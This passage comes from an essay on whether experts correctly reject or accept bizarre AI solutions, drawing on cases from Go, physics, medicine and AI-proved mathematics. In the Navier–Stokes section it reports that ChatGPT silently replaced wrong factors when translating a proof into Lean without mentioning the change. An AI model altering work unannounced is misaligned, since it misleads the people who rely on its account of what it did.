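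This suggests that an expert's sense of what looks right can extend to an AI's work, which is encouraging for the bracket engineer. However, four players is a very small group, and Schut and colleagues chose concepts that were teachable, so nobody knows how the grandmasters would have handled AlphaZero's most obscure ideas. The grandmasters also might have failed to think of the queen's retreat rather than rejected it, and they might have approved of it at once if somebody had suggested it. The missing chess experiment, with its mixture of winning and losing moves, would show whether grandmasters can recognize a good move when they are shown it.

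### A test that measured both kinds of error

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, ran a similar test on a different kind of AI output. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored twelve videos themselves, then saw the system's scores and explanations and said how far they agreed. Dong and colleagues had replaced some of the system's scores with wrong ones. They had warned the raters that the system could make mistakes, but did not tell them that some were deliberate.

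The raters disputed 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the system's correct scores. Their likelihood ratio was therefore about 4.4, which is worse than Ruth's but much better than Martin's. They caught larger errors more often, disputing 29% of the scores that were off by two points on the five-point scale and 55% of those off by four. They also caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% against 40%).

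With 26 planted errors and 80 correct scores in the comparison, these rates imply that about 59% of the raters' disputes were justified. If only one in twenty of the system's scores had been wrong, about 19% of disputes would have been justified at the same rates. A rater's dispute, like a doctor's gut feeling about a sick child, is therefore a reason to check a score but not to throw it out.

The raters seldom acted on what they noticed. They revised their own scores in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of the cases where the system was right. The AI system also caught a mistake that all twelve raters had missed. One video said that cells copy their DNA during the first stage of division, when in fact they do it earlier.

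The ratio of 4.4 probably overstates how well people would judge a strange bracket. Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that someone could verify by watching the video, and dropped those where the raters' consensus was unclear. The correct answers also came from a single researcher, who had read the system's comments before deciding. More importantly, the raters had no reason to find the correct scores for teaching videos stranger than the wrong ones, so the 10% doesn't show how often they would reject a correct solution that looked bizarre.

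None of these studies tested experts on a mix of correct and incorrect solutions that all looked strange, so none measured how often experts reject a correct solution because it looks wrong. Researchers could easily adapt EduPanel's design to measure this.

Researchers who run such a test need to be careful about the answer key, because written checks can reject correct work too. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems repair real software and automatic checks decide whether the repair works. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and in at least 59.4% of them flawed checks rejected correct solutions. Researchers who used those checks to grade a programmer would have marked her right for rejecting the same correct solutions.

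## Cases in which experts dismissed an AI's solution

The popular belief that experts misjudge strange AI solutions rests largely on a few famous stories. In most of them, the experts were puzzled, but it is hard to find anyone who firmly rejected the solution. Firm rejections appear more often in less famous cases, where the experts could usually explain what was wrong with the solution.

### Move 37

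In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Professionals thought this kind of move belonged closer to the edge, because playing it so far out gives the opponent too much territory. On the English-language broadcast, the professional Michael Redmond called it "a very strange move", and his co-host, the amateur Chris Garlock, said he had thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo, also found it odd but soon came to admire it.

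AlphaGo won that game and took the match 4–1. Redmond had said only that the move was strange, which was true, since AlphaGo's model of human play gave a person about a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. Garlock came closest to rejecting the move, but he was describing a passing first impression. The win doesn't prove that the move was good, since a player can make a mistake and still win.

Lee won the fourth game, which people seldom mention. After his brilliant move 78, AlphaGo played several moves that baffled the commentators, and these moves were bad. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the program made its mistake at move 79 and that its estimate of its chances of winning did not drop until around move 87. So within one week, experts found AlphaGo's play bizarre in two games, one in which it played well and one in which it played badly.

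### Designs that nobody could interpret

*Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2025) describes using software to look for better arrangements of the lasers and mirrors that detect ripples in space. Rana Adhikari, a physicist at Caltech, said in Ananthaswamy's *AI Comes Up with Bizarre Physics Experiments* (2025) that the first designs looked like a mess to him, and that he would have called them ridiculous if a student had brought them in.

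But the program that produced the designs had also calculated how well they would work, so he and his colleagues spent months finding out why. One design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring, and the team found that it used an old theoretical idea for reducing quantum noise. They estimated that it would make a detector 10 to 15% more sensitive. Nobody has built it, so the evidence for it is a simulation, as with a bracket that hasn't been tested.

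Adhikari's rejection is therefore hypothetical. He says he would have rejected the same drawing if it had come from a student. The calculation that came with it probably kept him from rejecting it.

The radio chips are even weaker evidence, because no well-known engineer looked at one of the good designs and insisted it would fail. Karahan and colleagues (2024) used AI to design the metal structures that guide signals on a wireless chip, and made and measured some of the chips. The layouts look almost random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work at Princeton, said that people can't really understand them but that they can work better than conventional ones. He also said that the software produces some faulty layouts, which human designers have to correct.

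### Two suspicions in medicine

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk than others. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals tended to send these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment more than made up for the extra danger. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) retells the story and reports the same pattern in a newer kind of model fitted to the records of 14,199 patients.

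The model's prediction matched the records, in which patients with asthma did die less often. The doctors objected because a hospital might use the prediction to send these patients home, without the treatment that had been protecting them. The most accurate model in the original project was a neural network that nobody could interpret. The researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the asthma pattern too and might have learned others that nobody had noticed.

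The sepsis case is less settled. Komorowski and colleagues (2018) trained a program, the AI Clinician, on intensive-care records to recommend doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. They reported that patients died least often when their doctors' doses matched the program's. Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined its recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether they made clinical sense. Records alone can't resolve the question, because doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients.

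To examine the worry more concretely, Festor and colleagues (2022), some of whom had built the program, worked with clinical experts to define four dangerous situations. They then counted how often doctors and the program made a hazardous choice in each. The program made fewer hazardous choices in three situations, and there was no clear difference in the fourth. The critics may still have been right that the evidence for the program's doses was weak, but anyone who rejected its advice as generally more dangerous than a doctor's would have been mistaken, at least about these hazards.

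### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most recent cases come from mathematics, where a computer can sometimes settle who was right. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof concludes that it can. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof involves a smooth outside force acting on the fluid.

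OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof astonished mathematicians, but there is little sign that they rejected it. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) quotes Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the method the AI used, as saying he was "a little bit in shock". The doubt in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) was about missing evidence, which OpenAI then supplied by publishing a written proof and a version in Lean, the proof-checking language. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reported on the first day that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence. Two weeks later, they still believed the result, according to *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (NPR, 2026). They complained instead that the 166 pages were,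 in the words of Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, "not written for humans".

After four weeks, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raised a more specific objection in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. A person or another AI has to translate a written argument into code before Lean can check it, and this translation can go wrong. As a small example, they wrote a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, although the expression equals 1 there. Asked to put this argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was sound, even though the written proof was still wrong.

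OpenAI's work contains similar mismatches. One lemma in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function to control another quantity, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and so proves slightly less. Another estimate differs in the code, as does the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean check doesn't show the written proof to be right, not that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

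An expert who distrusts an AI's proof may be right that a step in the written argument fails, even if the theorem is true and Lean has accepted a proof of it. Before counting her reaction as a false rejection, we need to know whether she was judging the theorem or the written argument.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Some mathematicians very quickly dismissed what they saw. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said that if a stranger had emailed them to him, he would probably have deleted them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to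 read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

These reactions come closest to the bracket engineer's. Neither man is reported to have named a mathematical error, and no one has reported whether the papers they disliked are correct. Deleting a stranger's proof of a famous problem is normally sensible, because nearly all such proofs are wrong. But Tao pointed out that bad writing is now a weaker sign of a bad proof than it used to be. Both men may well have known this, since they were complaining that they couldn't use the papers, which is fair even if a proof is correct.

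Other experts made judgments that are easy to confuse with rejection. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant. He was judging how interesting they were, and the other 23 could all be correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he expects some to contain serious errors, mainly those without Lean proofs.

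OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 more to repair proofs, claims or citations. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the mistake, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. If OpenAI did find them, this is a good example of a checkable fault but not of an outside expert's skill at spotting one.

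The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this figure doesn't show the error rate because nobody could have read the rest so soon. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI also posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and released only the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, no one can work out how often the model's answers are right.

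In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, objected at once. "Open" on his site meant that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the researchers involved soon admitted the mistake. Bloom was disputing that the solutions were new, and they may all have been correct.

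By November, some experts were accepting results they couldn't fully follow. At OpenAI's request, five physicists spent about two weeks assessing a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, is free of contradictions. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the right problem, but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. OpenAI picked the committee and hasn't released the written proof, so this is not quite independent confirmation.

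Later that month, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with the AI model Claude. He admitted that he didn't fully understand it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that James Maynard of Oxford was nevertheless 98 or 99% certain that it was correct. It adds that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the proof's code states the real problem, while Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists have certified the proof. Either way, Maynard's confidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that mathematicians reject whatever looks inhuman. His trust in the check seems to have outweighed any dislike of the proof.

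### Two studies that their reviewers rejected

AI research has no equivalent of Lean, so the verdict on a paper depends more on its reviewers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question from each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent with six days and $3,000 of computing on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling a language model's personality, and the other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for a leading conference.

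Both reviewers rejected the work, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa called the experiments in the personality paper "bizarre, and hard to understand", which sounds like a gut reaction, but he also listed faults. The agent had apparently hand-picked the personality traits it tested, and one of its measures might have been circular. Viet Nguyen objected mainly to the other paper's logic. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The score of the paper's replacement method also fell from 0.76 on artificial data to 0.60 on real data, where 0.5 is chance.

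The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in his own way, so they may have been prejudiced. But both thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own first attempts, so they evidently weren't put off by unfamiliar ideas. Other people can check most of the faults they named. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw many of the same failings.

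AI reviewers named many of the same faults, and the agents' own automated reviewer never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the automated reviewer may reject everything, so this doesn't show it can recognise good work. Since both papers were bad, Ruth and Martin would probably have given them the same verdict. A test that could tell Ruth from Martin would have to include some good papers, ideally also written by AI.

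### How feelings and stated faults fared

The table lists the cases in which an expert expressed some doubt and the doubt is simple enough to summarise.

| Case | First reaction or objection | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Strange, perhaps a mistake | AlphaGo won the game | Hours |
| AlphaGo's play in game four | Baffling | AlphaGo lost the game | Hours |
| Detector design | A mess | Simulation and study, but no working detector | Months |
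| Asthma model | Contradicted medical knowledge | An explanation from how hospitals treated the patients | Before anyone used the model |
| Erdős claim | The solutions weren't new | The existing papers | Very little |
| Withdrawn manuscripts | A wrong sign | Rechecking the argument | Under a day |
| Unreadable manuscripts | Garbage, or fit for the bin | Nothing reported so far | More than seven weeks |

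In these cases, experts were mostly right when they stated a specific fault, and had a mixed record when they relied on a feeling. But mistaken objections usually go unrecorded. If a referee says that a step in a proof fails and the author shows her that it doesn't, she withdraws the objection and the mistake goes unreported. Experts may therefore be wrong about specific faults much more often than these cases suggest.

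The difference in how people resolved the doubts is more reliable. Whether a sign is wrong doesn't depend on who checks it, so even a hostile reader and the company's own staff could agree about it within a day. Nobody can settle whether a manuscript is garbage until somebody reads it or checks it in Lean. An expert who names a fault saves her colleagues that work, even if she turns out to be wrong.

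### Why the cases can't give a rate

News coverage makes experts look worse than they are. Suppose experts reject 1,000 AI solutions and are right about 950. A mistaken rejection makes a good story, so journalists might report 25 of the 50 mistakes. They have little reason to report that an expert rejected a bad design, so they might report only 5 of the 950 correct rejections. Readers of these 30 stories may conclude that experts are wrong five times out of six, when the true figure is one in twenty.

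There is also a bias in the other direction, because mistaken rejections, like those of sound brackets, usually go unnoticed. AlphaGo could play move 37 without Redmond's approval, and Adhikari's team had months to study a puzzling design, but few rejected solutions are tried or studied like this. We can't tell from the cases whether the two biases cancel out or one is far larger.

The 722 manuscripts could show how often experts reject correct AI solutions and accept wrong ones, which the famous cases do not show. Mathematicians could read a random sample of the unchecked manuscripts now and record which ones they would reject, how sure they are and whether they can name a fault. Later checks would show which of these judgements were wrong, and OpenAI says it will keep adding Lean proofs and corrections. Someone would have to compare each Lean proof with the written argument and keep working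 on the manuscripts that are hard to formalise, since those are probably the most likely to be wrong.
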